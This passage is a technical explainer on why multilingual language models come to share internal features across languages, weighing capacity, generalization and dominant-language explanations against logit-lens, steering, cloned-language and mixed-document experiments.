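A single network could represent the same feature with separate directions for English and French and still predict both languages well. Convergence explains why one set of features would suit both languages, but not why a model would use one set, so something in joint training has to bring the directions together.

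Shared features most likely arise because both languages pass through the same weights. For example, a later layer detects largeness by measuring how far a vector extends in a particular direction. If the layer learned this from English text and the French feature points in a different direction, the layer won't detect largeness in French. Training on French text can then either build a second detector or adjust the earlier layers so that French largeness points in the English direction. Adjusting the earlier layers immediately makes everything that later layers have learned to do with largeness work for French too, so it will often reduce the loss faster.

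Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested how much transfer between languages depends on shared weights. They used old BERT-style models with eight layers, each trained on English and one other language. They gave the two languages separate copies of some parts, then finetuned the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives accuracy on this task in the other language, where guessing would score about 33%.

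| Model | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.6% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| No tokens in common | 72.1% | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| Extra words in common | 74.0% | 69.8% | 72.1% |
| Separate embeddings | 72.7% | 63.6% | 60.8% |
| Separate layers 1–3 | 72.4% | 65.0% | 63.1% |
| Separate layers 1–6 | 61.9% | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| Separate embeddings and layers 1–6 | 51.6% | 35.8% | 34.4% |

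Giving each language separate parts of the model did little harm until the languages shared only the top two layers. Performance on Russian and Chinese then fell almost to chance, though performance on French didn't. Wu and colleagues conclude that shared weights are the most important factor, and Wu's thesis reaches the same conclusion. The size of the drop may be misleading, because the researchers froze the separate parts during finetuning. A model with six separate layers had only two layers left to train, so it may have learned the task itself less well.

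Wu and colleagues also compared models trained on one language with models trained on two. Joint training raised CKA only slightly, and the increase was smaller for distant languages. So joint training seems to change the arrangement of concepts only a little. Together with Zhou and colleagues' results, this suggests that joint training mainly gives the languages common directions.

None of this favours the generalization explanation over the capacity explanation, though. Wu and colleagues suggest that models align languages to "reduce their capacity budget". If a model represents largeness along the same direction in French and English, it doesn't need a second detector, and both languages help train the first. An experiment that gives each language separate layers removes both advantages, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. Shared weights don't guarantee shared directions either,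 since even cloned languages with equal amounts of text can fail to align.

### Names, numbers and other shared tokens

The process also needs a starting point. Names and numerals are an obvious one, because tokens such as "Paris" and "1995" are often written the same way in English and French and occur in similar contexts. A feature that responds to such a token is active in both languages from the beginning, and features for the surrounding words could then become shared too.

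Shared tokens matter less than one might think. Wu and colleagues removed them by marking every token with its language, so that English "Paris" and French "Paris" became different tokens. Accuracy fell by only about one point on average, as the table above shows. They also added shared words by replacing some words with dictionary translations. Accuracy rose most for Chinese, by almost four points.

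Giving each language its own embeddings did more harm than removing the shared tokens. Separate embeddings also meant separate output layers, so Wu and colleagues take the result as a sign that a shared output layer helps connect the languages. But the languages also stopped sharing position embeddings, and the random words that BERT's training inserts could no longer come from the other language. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

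In Li and colleagues' clone experiment, the two languages shared no tokens, and the model saw no translations. The embeddings of corresponding words still became more similar during training, so the languages can begin to align from patterns of use alone. This is easier with a clone than with real languages, because the clone has exactly the same grammar and word frequencies as English.

The effect of matching a small number of words may also spread to the rest of the vocabulary. When Li and colleagues matched only the most frequent 25% of words before training, perplexity on the clone fell from 21.6 to 17.0, almost as far as when they matched every word. Predictions also improved for the unmatched words.

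### Translations and mixed-language text

Even text that developers collect for a single language contains translations. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the training text of PaLM, a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion parameters. They found that 1.4% of stretches of up to about 2,000 tokens contained both English and another language. Only 0.34% contained a sentence together with its translation, but this still came to more than 30 million sentence pairs across 44 languages.

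Languages with more text of their own also had more translations (correlation 0.94). So if English shares more features with French than with Amharic, the cause could be that French has more text or that it has more translations. Researchers can't easily separate these causes by comparing existing models, so they have to remove the translations and train again.

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion parameters, each on 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of German, Spanish or French. They used a language detector and then a large language model to find documents that combine English with the other language, which made up about 2% of the total. Of these, 14% contained translations and 72% mixed the languages without translating, as when an English article quotes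 a French song. The rest combined unrelated text, such as an English page with a French software notice.

They trained four models: one on all the data, one without any of these documents, one with only the translations put back, and one with only the mixed text put back. The table gives average scores for translation, in BLEU (overlap with human translations, from 0 to 100), and for two tests in which the question and the passage are in different languages.

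| Training text | Translation | Questions (XQuAD) | Questions (MLQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 | 27.5 | 23.2 |
| Translations restored | 20.2 | 31.7 | 22.1 |
| Mixed text restored | 12.4 | 29.5 | 19.7 |

(For the three filtered versions, the scores for the six directions of translation average one or so points higher than these published averages, but the order is the same.)

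Translation depended heavily on a tiny amount of translated text in the training data, while answering questions across languages hardly did. But translation is a demanding test of shared features, because a model can represent a sentence's meaning and still write in the wrong language. When Shao and colleagues asked for German, the model trained without bilingual documents wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on all the data. Even when it wrote in German, its translations scored less than half as high as the other model's. It tended to keep the general meaning but lose details. For example, it translated "kids" as *Familie* (family).

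The activations show the same pattern. Shao and colleagues checked, for 3,000 sentences and 2,000 words, whether the closest vector in the other language belonged to the right translation. Around the middle of the network, the model trained on everything matched 93.7% of sentences, and the model trained without bilingual documents matched 92.5%. For words, the figures were 68.7% and 55.1%. The gap for words was 21 points in an earlier layer.

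The matching used no rotation, so it tests whether the languages share directions and not just similar geometry. Even at the last layer, the model trained without bilingual documents matched 79% of sentences, whereas Zhou and colleagues' separately trained models matched 0.2% until the team rotated them. The models and sentences differ between the two studies, but the contrast is so large that joint training must account for most of it. Bilingual documents don't seem necessary for aligning the meanings of whole sentences, at least for these languages, but they matter more for distinguishing one word from another.

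This may not hold more widely. English, German, Spanish and French share an alphabet and many similar words, so the models still had shared tokens to start from. Dufter and Schütze's small BERT, which had no such tokens, aligned its languages much less well when trained without parallel text. The early shared concepts that Körner and colleagues found in EuroLLM may also depend partly on translations.

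Ordinary mixed-language text did little in Shao and colleagues' experiment, although there was about five times as much of it, probably because the parts of such a document in each language usually differ in content. Replacing single words with their translations is more informative because each translation then appears in exactly the same context as the original word. When Li and colleagues used only such replacements, without matching the words beforehand, perplexity on the clone fell from 21.6 to 19.7, but the score on facts rose only from 26.5% to 30.2%.

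### Do larger models need less help?

If larger models find correspondences between languages more easily, they should depend less on translated text. Briakou and colleagues found that larger models did depend less on it when they compared small versions of PaLM. For languages with plenty of text, removing the detected translations from the training data lowered scores for translation into English by 7.4 BLEU in models with 1 billion parameters, but mostly by 2 to 3 BLEU in models with 8 billion. The larger models may have found more matches in ordinary text, or they may have made better use of translations that the search missed, since it could not detect translations of single words or phrases.

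Wu's thesis offers similar evidence. Extra training on translated sentences improved multilingual BERT on some tasks but didn't improve XLM-R, a later model trained on much more text. Because the amount of training again differs between the models, the result can't be attributed to size.

The PREALIGN models provide a better-controlled comparison, because models of every size had the same training text and the same help, which was learning in advance which words correspond across languages. This help lowered perplexity in Chinese, German, Arabic and Russian by an average of 10% in the smallest model (150 million parameters) and 6% in the largest (1.3 billion), so the larger model needed less help with prediction. But on facts learned in English, the help raised the average score by 28 points in the smallest model and 26 in the largest, even though the largest transferred far more facts across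 languages without it.

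## Does a dominant training language cause the other languages to share its features?

Most of the models described so far learned from far more English than any other language. According to the dominant-language explanation, this imbalance causes the sharing, because the model first builds features for English and then reuses them for the other languages. The explanation claims both that the shared features lie closest to the dominant language and that its dominance in training caused the sharing.

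A model's shared features could lean towards English because most of its training text was English, even if its languages would have shared those features anyway. A dominant language could also cause the sharing but leave the features equally close to every language. Researchers have studied whether features lean towards the dominant language much more than whether that language causes the sharing, mostly with a technique called the logit lens.

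### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A model normally predicts the next token only after its last layer. It compares the final activation vector h with a vector uₜ for every token t in its vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(uₜ · h) / Σₛ exp(uₛ · h)

where the sum runs over all tokens s. The activation vectors have the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply the same formula to a middle layer. This is the logit lens, and it gives a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped there.

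Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama 2, a 2023 model family that is now well out of date. English made up 89.7% of its training text and Chinese 0.13%. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then asked for the Chinese for *fleur* (花, "flower"). The team chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents, so they could read the probabilities of 花 and "flower" directly.

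In the first half of the layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's and rose steeply in the last five layers. The pattern was similar in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

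Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts rather than English words, but that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They don't think the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese, because the lens detects only the part of an activation that lies along the vectors for output tokens. They measured the size of this part in the largest model, on a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%. It stayed around 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30% as the prediction changed from English to Chinese. The lens therefore misses most of what the middle layers represent.

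They may be only slightly closer. The formula exponentiates the scores, so if "flower" scores 3 points more than 花, its probability is e³ ≈ 20 times as high. The lens can show which language is closest, but it exaggerates the difference.

How the tokenizer splits words also seems to matter. When the task was to repeat a word, the Chinese word became more probable at the same time as the English one, while in the other languages the English word came first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Some of the apparent preference for English may therefore come from the tokenizer's vocabulary rather than the concepts.

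### Steering with English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences in four models from 2024. As the models wrote in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, the researchers checked whether the English equivalent of each word showed up in the logit lens. In Mandarin, it showed up for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in the more multilingual Aya-23-35B. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while in Llama and Aya, at least, articles and prepositions rarely did.

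They also changed the models' output with *steering vectors*. To make a model write about love, for example, one can subtract its activations for "hate" from those for "love" and add a multiple of the difference while it writes:

h ← h + γ · (h(love) − h(hate))

where γ sets the strength. Schut and colleagues built such vectors for many topics from sentences in each of five languages, then tried to make the models write about those topics in a chosen language. A trial succeeded if the target word appeared and the text stayed coherent. In general, English vectors worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in.

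This is stronger evidence than the lens alone because it involves a causal effect. According to Schut and colleagues, it suggests that the models don't have a universal space of concepts, because if they did, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

But English vectors might instead steer best because they are better estimates of a language-neutral direction. Suppose that a topic has one direction s, which is no closer to English than to Dutch, and that the sentences in each language give an estimate s + n, where n is an error. The models probably represent English sentences most accurately, so the English estimate would have the smallest error. The errors could be considerable, because the dataset had only ten such sentences per word and language.

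Another of their experiments suggests that at least some facts have a component shared across languages. They took the activations for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch, for example, and blended them in varying proportions. If each consists of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, blending should change the language of the answer but not the city. The results roughly matched this prediction. Accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages, though the models tended to answer in English.

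### When English has less of the text

If the shared features lean towards English because of its share of the training text, they should lean towards other languages in models trained on a different mix. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three models of 13 billion parameters. The last column gives the language that the logit lens favoured in the middle layers when the models wrote Japanese.

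| Model | English | Japanese | Training tokens | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | 2 trillion | English |
| Swallow | 10% | 90% | 100 billion, added to Llama 2's | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | 300 billion | Mostly Japanese |

The favoured language seems to follow the training text, but it also depends on the output language. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured English over Japanese when it wrote French, and Japanese over English when it wrote Chinese.

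Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model relies more on whichever of its main languages is closer to the output language. Shared spelling could explain part of this. They chose words that are written differently in Chinese and Japanese, but their example, "principle", has the same first character in both (原则 in Chinese, 原則 in Japanese). Swallow also did not follow this pattern when translating between French and Chinese.

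The lean towards one language can affect content as well as vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues asked questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as the month in which the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers leaned towards answers that fitted the culture of the language they favoured, and later layers moved towards the right answer. The test used only a small set of questions.

Training on many languages appears to weaken the preference for English but not remove it. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared the multilingual Aya-23-8B with Llama 3.1-8B, whose training text was mostly English. In one example of translation from English to Chinese, Aya's later middle layers gave noticeable probability to several languages, including Japanese, which had no part in the task. English dominated most layers in Llama 3.1, while Chinese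 dominated most layers in a Llama 2 model adapted to Chinese.

Across 54 translation tasks, Aya differed significantly from Llama in at least seven of 13 languages, but English still had significantly higher probabilities than the other languages. Aya's pretraining text is not public, so this could simply mean that English was the most common language in it. The results only "partially" support Trinley and colleagues' hypothesis that a balanced model uses several languages at once.

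Models may not need a consistent internal language. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) filled part of the prompts for LLM-jp-3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 with distracting text in various languages, then measured how consistently the middle layers favoured one language. When the questions about culture and the distracting text were both in English, greater consistency correlated with higher accuracy in LLM-jp-3 (0.97) but with lower accuracy in Gemma 3 (−0.98). Each correlation comes from only five data points, so neither is strong evidence about cause, but the results give no sign that every model depends on a single internal language.

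### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues take an intermediate view of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They find that its middle layers contain genuinely multilingual features, but English is the default output language. For example, a feature for largeness leads to an English word unless other features redirect the output to another language, such as French.

This could explain much of the logit lens evidence. The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last, which skips the layers that do most of the redirecting, so the default language appears. It would also explain why neurons chosen from Spanish sentences made BLOOM write in English late in training. Neither result would then mean that the concepts themselves are English.

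*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* offers some support from other models. It found a few features in the last layers that are active on at least half of the tokens in a particular language. The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others, as one would expect if the model needs less redirecting to produce that language. Turning off one language's features and adding another's made the right word in the new language much more likely, but usually did not make it the most likely word without further changes.

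The shared features probably lie closer to the dominant language, at least where they connect to the output. But this doesn't show that the dominant language caused the sharing. To test that, researchers have to vary each language's share of the training text.

### Two clones, equal or unequal

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, did this with cloned languages. Most of their models had 12 layers and 85 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and learned from 1.2 billion tokens of English books. The researchers randomly assigned each passage to one clone, so there was no parallel text.

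The researchers measured the benefit of the other languages as *token efficiency*:

token efficiency = tokens a single-language model would need for the same perplexity / tokens of that language the model actually saw

A value of 2 means that the other languages helped as much as doubling a language's own text. A value below 1 means that they did harm.

| Training text | Perplexity, clone 1 | Perplexity, clone 2 | Token efficiency, clone 1 | Token efficiency, clone 2 |
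|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clones, 50/50 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Two clones, 90/10 | 22.5 | 32.8 | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| Ten clones, 10% each | 35.5 | 35.7 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| Ten clones, 50% for clone 1 | 24.6 | 33.4 | 1.15 | 3.56 |

When the two clones had equal amounts of text, training on both made the model slightly worse at predicting each, although what it learned from one could have applied perfectly to the other. Separate models, each trained on one half, would have reached a better perplexity of 25.3. With a 90/10 split, the rarer clone had only 120 million tokens, but the model predicted it as well as a single-language model trained on about 250 million.

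The embeddings of corresponding tokens were also more similar after unbalanced training. Their average cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle) was 0.28, whereas after balanced training it was 0.02, which means they were almost unrelated. The main text gives the 0.28 figure for a 90/10 split, but the appendix gives it for 95/5.

The difference between balanced and 90/10 training was even larger for gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training step would change the model's weights. Schäfer and colleagues computed it for the same text in each clone, and the average similarity between the two gradients was 0.07 after balanced training and 0.53 after 90/10 training. Learning from a passage in one clone would therefore also tend to improve the unbalanced model's predictions in the other.

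The balanced model may still have shared some features across languages in its middle layers. In layers 3 to 6, its activations for equivalent texts had a similarity of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.96 in the unbalanced model. The gap was much larger in layer 10, at 0.46 compared with 0.90. The absolute values are hard to interpret because a model's activations can be fairly similar whatever the text, and there is no comparison with unrelated passages.

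### The same text in a different order

Changing the split also changes how much text each language has. This makes token efficiencies hard to compare, because a language with little text can benefit more from the others anyway. Schäfer and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by varying only the order of the text. They trained a model on a 90/10 split for the first half of training and a 10/90 split for the second half, so both clones ended up with the same total amount of text.

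With the standard amount of text, this lowered the initially rare clone's perplexity from 26.1 to 24.4 and raised the other's slightly, to 26.5. With three times as much text, perplexity fell for both clones, from 22.2 to 21.5 for one and 19.3 for the other. This is good evidence that imbalance during training can itself help languages benefit from each other, at least when they are perfect copies.

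The model still has to be trained on both languages throughout. When it was trained on one clone and then only on the other, it forgot the first, and its perplexity on that clone exceeded a billion. Its perplexity on the second clone was also poor (31.4), perhaps because the learning rate was already low by then.

Imbalance could help because the model learns one language faster. When two clones have equal amounts of text, the model's features for both improve at the same rate, so neither set is the obvious one to reuse for the other clone. With a 90/10 split, the features for the common clone become useful while those for the rare clone are still crude. Adapting the rare clone's embeddings to the existing features is then quicker than learning new features, though this presumably requires later layers that both clones use. Schäfer and colleagues found no such effect of imbalance in word2vec,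 an older method that learns word vectors without shared layers.

### How much does dominance add?

The experiments with ten clones suggest that dominance isn't necessary. When each clone had 10% of the text, the other nine helped it as much as another 70% of its own text would have. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that limited capacity led the model to share. But each clone also had much less text of its own than in the balanced pair, so pooling examples would have helped it more. The result therefore fits both the capacity and generalization explanations.

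Their results also allow a comparison in which a clone always has 120 million tokens of its own:

| Other training text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 48.4 |
| Nine clones with 120 million tokens each | 35.7 |
| One clone with 1,080 million tokens | 32.8 |

Measured by loss (the logarithm of perplexity), the nine small clones provide about 78% of the benefit of the dominant clone. Dominance helps, but most of the benefit here doesn't depend on it. The comparison is imperfect because the number of languages also changes.

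A dominant training language isn't enough to make other languages share its features. In Li and colleagues' PREALIGN experiment, English had 100 times as much text as its clone, but the model transferred almost no facts from English to the clone when it had no help matching words between the two.

### English and French

Schäfer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with English and French books. In one version, the languages had separate tokens. In the other, they merged tokens with the same spelling, as an ordinary tokenizer would. The table compares balanced training with training in which 10% of the text was in the second language (the second clone, or French).

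| Languages | Token efficiency of the second language, 50/50 | The same, 90/10 | Gradient similarity, 50/50 | The same, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clones | 0.89 | 2.08 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| English and French, separate tokens | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| English and French, merged tokens | 0.88 | 1.27 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

When French was rare, it benefited from English, but much less than the second clone did. The gradients were no more similar than after balanced training, and overall, the activations for translated sentences were no more similar either. So imbalance improved predictions in French without any sign that the two languages shared more of their representations. French may have gained more simply because it had less text of its own.

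The other results with real languages were also weaker. The benefit for French shrank with longer training, and its token efficiency eventually fell below 1. Training mostly on English and then mostly on French gave worse results in both languages than an even split throughout (with merged tokens, perplexities of 28.9 and 19.3 instead of 26.0 and 19.0).

Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models this small rely mainly on surface patterns, which clones share but English and French mostly don't. If so, larger models might respond to imbalance more like the models trained on clones, because larger models represent more of the meaning, but this is still a conjecture. There is good evidence that dominance causes sharing between clones, but the evidence for real languages is inconclusive.

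### Shared features without a dominant language

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports the most direct test with real languages. It describes four 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters, trained on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90% of the text, and the other languages split the rest equally. A fifth model was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. All five models used the same tokenizer, which was trained on equal amounts of text in each language so that it wouldn't favor English for having more text.

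The team gave every feature a score for how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. If p_l is the proportion of the texts activating a feature that are in language l, the score is the entropy of these proportions, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = −Σ p_l ln p_l / ln 5

A feature scores 0 if it is active only in Arabic, 1 if it is active equally often in all five languages, and ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 if it is active equally often in just two of them. The team then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

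In all the 12-layer models, the average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model without English followed the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Multilingual features therefore do not require English or any other dominant language in the training text. This fits the evidence that separately trained models can develop similar geometry, though that evidence concerns representations that can be aligned rather than shared features.

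The researchers go further and call the shared space "a fundamental architectural property, not an artifact of English dominance". But the result shows only that sharing can arise without dominance. Dominance might still increase sharing, speed it up or determine which features the languages share. Similar curves across the mixtures don't rule this out, because they show where multilingual features occur, not how many concepts the languages share. The entropy score, unlike the overlap score, doesn't test whether a feature responds to the same content in a text and its translation. A feature for commas would have an entropy score close to 1 if it were equally common in every language.

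One example hints that too much dominance can harm sharing. When the models had to give the opposite of "men", most of them used a group of features for men and women in several languages. In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic circuit lacked this group, and the model gave the wrong answer. Adding the group artificially corrected the answer, and the group appeared in Arabic when English made up only 50% of the training data. Arabic had about 90 million training tokens in the first mixture and about 440 million in the second, so the first model may have had too little Arabic text to connect Arabic to the shared features.

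The team also reports an effect in the other direction, with the overlap between features specific to English and features specific to other languages rising from 77% to 84% as English went from 20% to 90% of the text. But a feature counts as specific to a language only if at least half of the texts that activate it are in that language. It could be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those texts were in each, which should almost never happen. The percentages don't fit this definition, so they are not good evidence that English causes the other languages to share its features.

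A balanced mix worked here, although Schäfer and colleagues' two balanced clones remained largely separate. This may be because real languages share names, numerals and some spellings, while the clones shared no tokens. The two studies also used different measures, and the clones may well have shared features in the middle layers. Shao and colleagues' balanced models of real languages also aligned most sentences without bilingual documents. A dominant language may be most useful when nothing else connects the languages.

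Körner and colleagues found shared concepts in EuroLLM's earliest checkpoints, which also counts against the idea that a model builds its features for English first.

The 4-layer models in the cross-layer transcoder study had similar scores at every layer, without the rise and fall. The team suggests that the pattern requires a minimum size. However, these models were trained on translated children's stories rather than web text, so the training data, and not size or depth, might explain the difference. The flat curve shows only that shared features weren't concentrated in the middle layers, and the models may still have had some.

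### Could dominance explain growth with size?

Making a model larger doesn't change how much of its training text is in English. All the PREALIGN models trained on the same mix, about 96% English, yet the larger ones carried over more facts from English. English's dominance could have helped at every size, but it can't explain the difference between sizes by itself.

A larger model may learn more English features, which would give it more to reuse for other languages. But this wouldn't necessarily increase the proportion of features the languages share. If a small model reuses 40 of its 100 English features for Chinese, and a large model reuses 400 of its 1,000, the proportion is 40% in both. For the proportion to rise, the larger model has to reuse English features for Chinese at a higher rate.

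If a dominant language caused the others to share its features, that could explain why sharing also increased between French and Chinese in Anthropic's comparison. Suppose French reuses 80% of the English features and Chinese independently reuses 60%. They then have 48% of the English features in common. If a larger model raised these rates to 90% and 80%, they would have 72% in common, even with no direct connection between French and Chinese. But dominance alone doesn't explain why the rates would rise. A larger model might be better at detecting that a Chinese word and an English word play the same role, but the generalization explanation already relies on that ability, which would increase sharing even without a dominant language.

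Schäfer and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on size, with mixed results. With a 90/10 split, the rarer clone's token efficiency was lower at 85 million parameters than at either 11 million or 303 million. They suggest that limited capacity increased the benefit in the smallest model and better generalization increased it in the largest. For English and French, the rarer language's token efficiency almost doubled in a larger model. They report only performance for the different sizes, so it is unclear whether the languages also shared more features.

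Larger models also don't clearly depend more on English. Wendler and colleagues found that all three sizes of Llama 2 route words through English in much the same way. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models route more words through English because they have less room for other representations. Their results give this limited support, since Aya routed the fewest words through English despite having half as many parameters as the Llama model they tested. If they are right, though, larger models rely less on English while sharing more features across languages, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that English dominance drives the increase in sharing.

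## Which predictions would tell the three explanations apart?

Most results so far fit more than one explanation. Researchers can test the explanations by changing one thing about training and checking whether sharing rises or falls, provided the explanations predict different directions. The table lists these predictions for five such changes. For the capacity explanation, it uses the simple version, in which models share features because they lack room for separate ones.

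| Change | Capacity | Generalization | Dominant language |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters, same text | Less sharing | Probably more | No firm prediction |
| More text, same parameters | More | Less, where concepts differ slightly | No firm prediction |
| More languages, same parameters | More | More | No firm prediction |
| Larger share for one language, same total | No firm prediction | More | More |
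| No translated or mixed-language text | Less, mainly in large models | Less, mainly in small models | No firm prediction |

### Where the entries come from

More parameters leave more room for separate copies, so the capacity explanation predicts less sharing in larger models, at least among those large enough to build shared features at all. The generalization explanation probably predicts more sharing, because a larger model should find more of the correspondences between languages, though it also relies less on examples from other languages. The dominant-language explanation makes no definite prediction, because that language's share of the training text stays the same.

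More text at a fixed size gives the model more to fit into the same space, so capacity predicts more sharing. (The text has to be new, since repeating old text adds little to learn.) Generalization predicts the opposite for some concepts. As in the quicksand example, sharing pays only if

δ² < σ² (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where δ is again the mismatch between the languages. Four times as much text halves the largest δ worth tolerating, so languages should share fewer of the concepts that differ slightly between them. Cloned languages have no mismatch, so this test needs real ones.

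The closest existing evidence comes from clones, though. When Schäfer and colleagues doubled and then tripled the text for two balanced clones, token efficiency fell from 0.89 to 0.73 and then 0.64. The growing demand on the model apparently didn't lead to good use of what the clones had in common. But token efficiency measures performance, so it could fall without any change in sharing.

Adding languages doesn't separate the capacity explanation from the generalization explanation, because both predict more sharing. If the amount of text per language stays fixed, merging the copies of a concept frees one copy with two languages and nine with ten. It also removes half of the estimation error with two languages and 90% with ten. Much of the capacity argument here again depends on weights rather than width. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026)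 proves that the capacity of the representation space needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to preserve its quality.

Giving one language a larger share of the data is also a poor test of dominance, because generalization predicts more sharing under imbalance without giving the dominant language any special role. If n₁ + n₂ stays fixed, the right-hand side of the condition above is 2.8 times as large with a 90/10 split as with an even one. Capacity makes no firm prediction, because a crowded model could either merge a rare language's features or drop them. Changing only the order of the text, as Schäfer and colleagues did, is a better test because each language ends up with the same number of examples.

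Removing translations and mixed-language text should reduce sharing under almost any explanation, since the model loses evidence about which words correspond. The explanations differ on which models should lose most. Under the capacity explanation, large models should lose more, because small models are under more pressure to find the correspondences in other ways. Under the generalization explanation, small models should lose more, because large models are better at finding the correspondences in ordinary text. The existing evidence is mixed. Separate position embeddings did more damage to the larger of Dufter and Schütze's two models, but removing translations did more damage to the smaller versions of PaLM. Shao and colleagues removed bilingual documents at only one model size, so their experiment can't show whether the effect depends on size.

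### Which languages end up close together?

The explanations also predict different patterns of sharing between pairs of languages. If a dominant language such as English is the only link between Spanish and Portuguese, the proportion of English features that the two have in common is the product of the proportions that each reuses. Both should therefore share more features with English than with each other. Generalization instead predicts that similar languages share more, because the mismatches between them are smaller, so Spanish should share more with Portuguese than with English.

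Similarity between languages matters. The overlap between the toxicity features in *Qwen-Scope* varied with linguistic distance. Longpre and colleagues found that sharing a script and sharing a language family were each associated with better transfer. Transfer scores averaged −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for other pairs, where 0 means no transfer.

Tokenizers could also explain the effect of script, since they often cut text in non-Latin scripts into more pieces. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, tested this by training models of about a billion parameters with four kinds of tokenizer. Adding English text helped French most, made little difference to German and slightly harmed Arabic and Chinese. The languages ranked in the same order with every kind of tokenizer, including one that divided its vocabulary fairly.

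There is also some evidence of a hub, but it is harder to interpret. In Longpre and colleagues' estimates, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But these estimates are for models trained on equal amounts of two languages, so English didn't dominate the training text. It may help for other reasons, such as the quality or variety of English web text. A convincing test would make a different language dominant. Good evidence for the dominant-language explanation would be Spanish moving closer to Chinese than to Portuguese when Chinese supplied most of the text.

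### Which features become shared first?

If the capacity explanation is right, a model should first merge the features that take the most weights to compute, and smaller models should start merging earlier because they run short of capacity sooner.

For generalization, it helps to weight the error on a concept by how often each language uses it. Sharing then reduces the total error by σ², however common the concept is, but the mismatch adds

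δ² n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

With 20 examples in Icelandic and 2,000 in English, this comes to about 20δ². With 2,000 in each language, it is 1,000δ². So among concepts that match equally well, rare ones should end up shared more often than common ones. The rare ones may still become shared later, because the model needs examples to learn that two words correspond.

The dominance explanation predicts that a model trained mostly on English will have a good feature for baseball before it has one for mahjong. English and Chinese should therefore share a feature for baseball before they share one for mahjong, even if Chinese text mentions mahjong more often. The generalization explanation predicts that it shouldn't matter which of the two languages supplies most of the examples.

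The most relevant observations come from *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compared the features of the multilingual model BLOOM at different points in training. Early in training, after about 6 billion tokens, the model had a separate English feature for detecting the main verb. Features like this later merged across languages, and shared features for more complex constructions, such as an adjective followed by a preposition, appeared in the final stages. This order doesn't favor any of the explanations, because a model probably learns complex constructions late even in a single language. To test the predictions, researchers would have to compare concepts that are equally complex but differ in how often each language mentions them.

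### Comparing models that predict equally well

A larger model trained on the same text usually predicts every language better, so it may share more features across languages simply because it has learned each language better. A matched-loss comparison removes this difference by comparing a fully trained small model with an earlier checkpoint of a large one, chosen so that both have the same prediction loss in each language.

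One checkpoint of the large model will rarely match the small model's loss in every language at once. Suppose the small model finishes with a loss of 3.0 in English and 3.6 in Chinese. The large model might reach 3.0 in English after 30% of its training and 3.6 in Chinese only after 36%. Researchers could save many checkpoints from large models trained on slightly different mixtures of languages, then estimate how many features a large model shares across languages when its losses are 3.0 in English and 3.6 in Chinese.

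If models share features mainly because their capacity is limited, the large model should share less than the small one, since it has more room and has seen less text. If it shares more, limited capacity cannot be the main reason. If the two share equally, the advantage of larger models in ordinary comparisons probably comes from competence. Zhou and colleagues give some reason to expect this, since their separately trained models had more similar geometry when they predicted their languages better.

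This comparison is imperfect because two models can have the same average loss while one is better at grammar and the other knows more facts. If sharing features is what makes a model good at Chinese, matching the loss also hides part of the effect. The matched models differ in the amount of training text as well as in size, so researchers also need to compare models trained on identical text. If the larger model shares more in both comparisons, neither better prediction nor more text is likely to be the reason.

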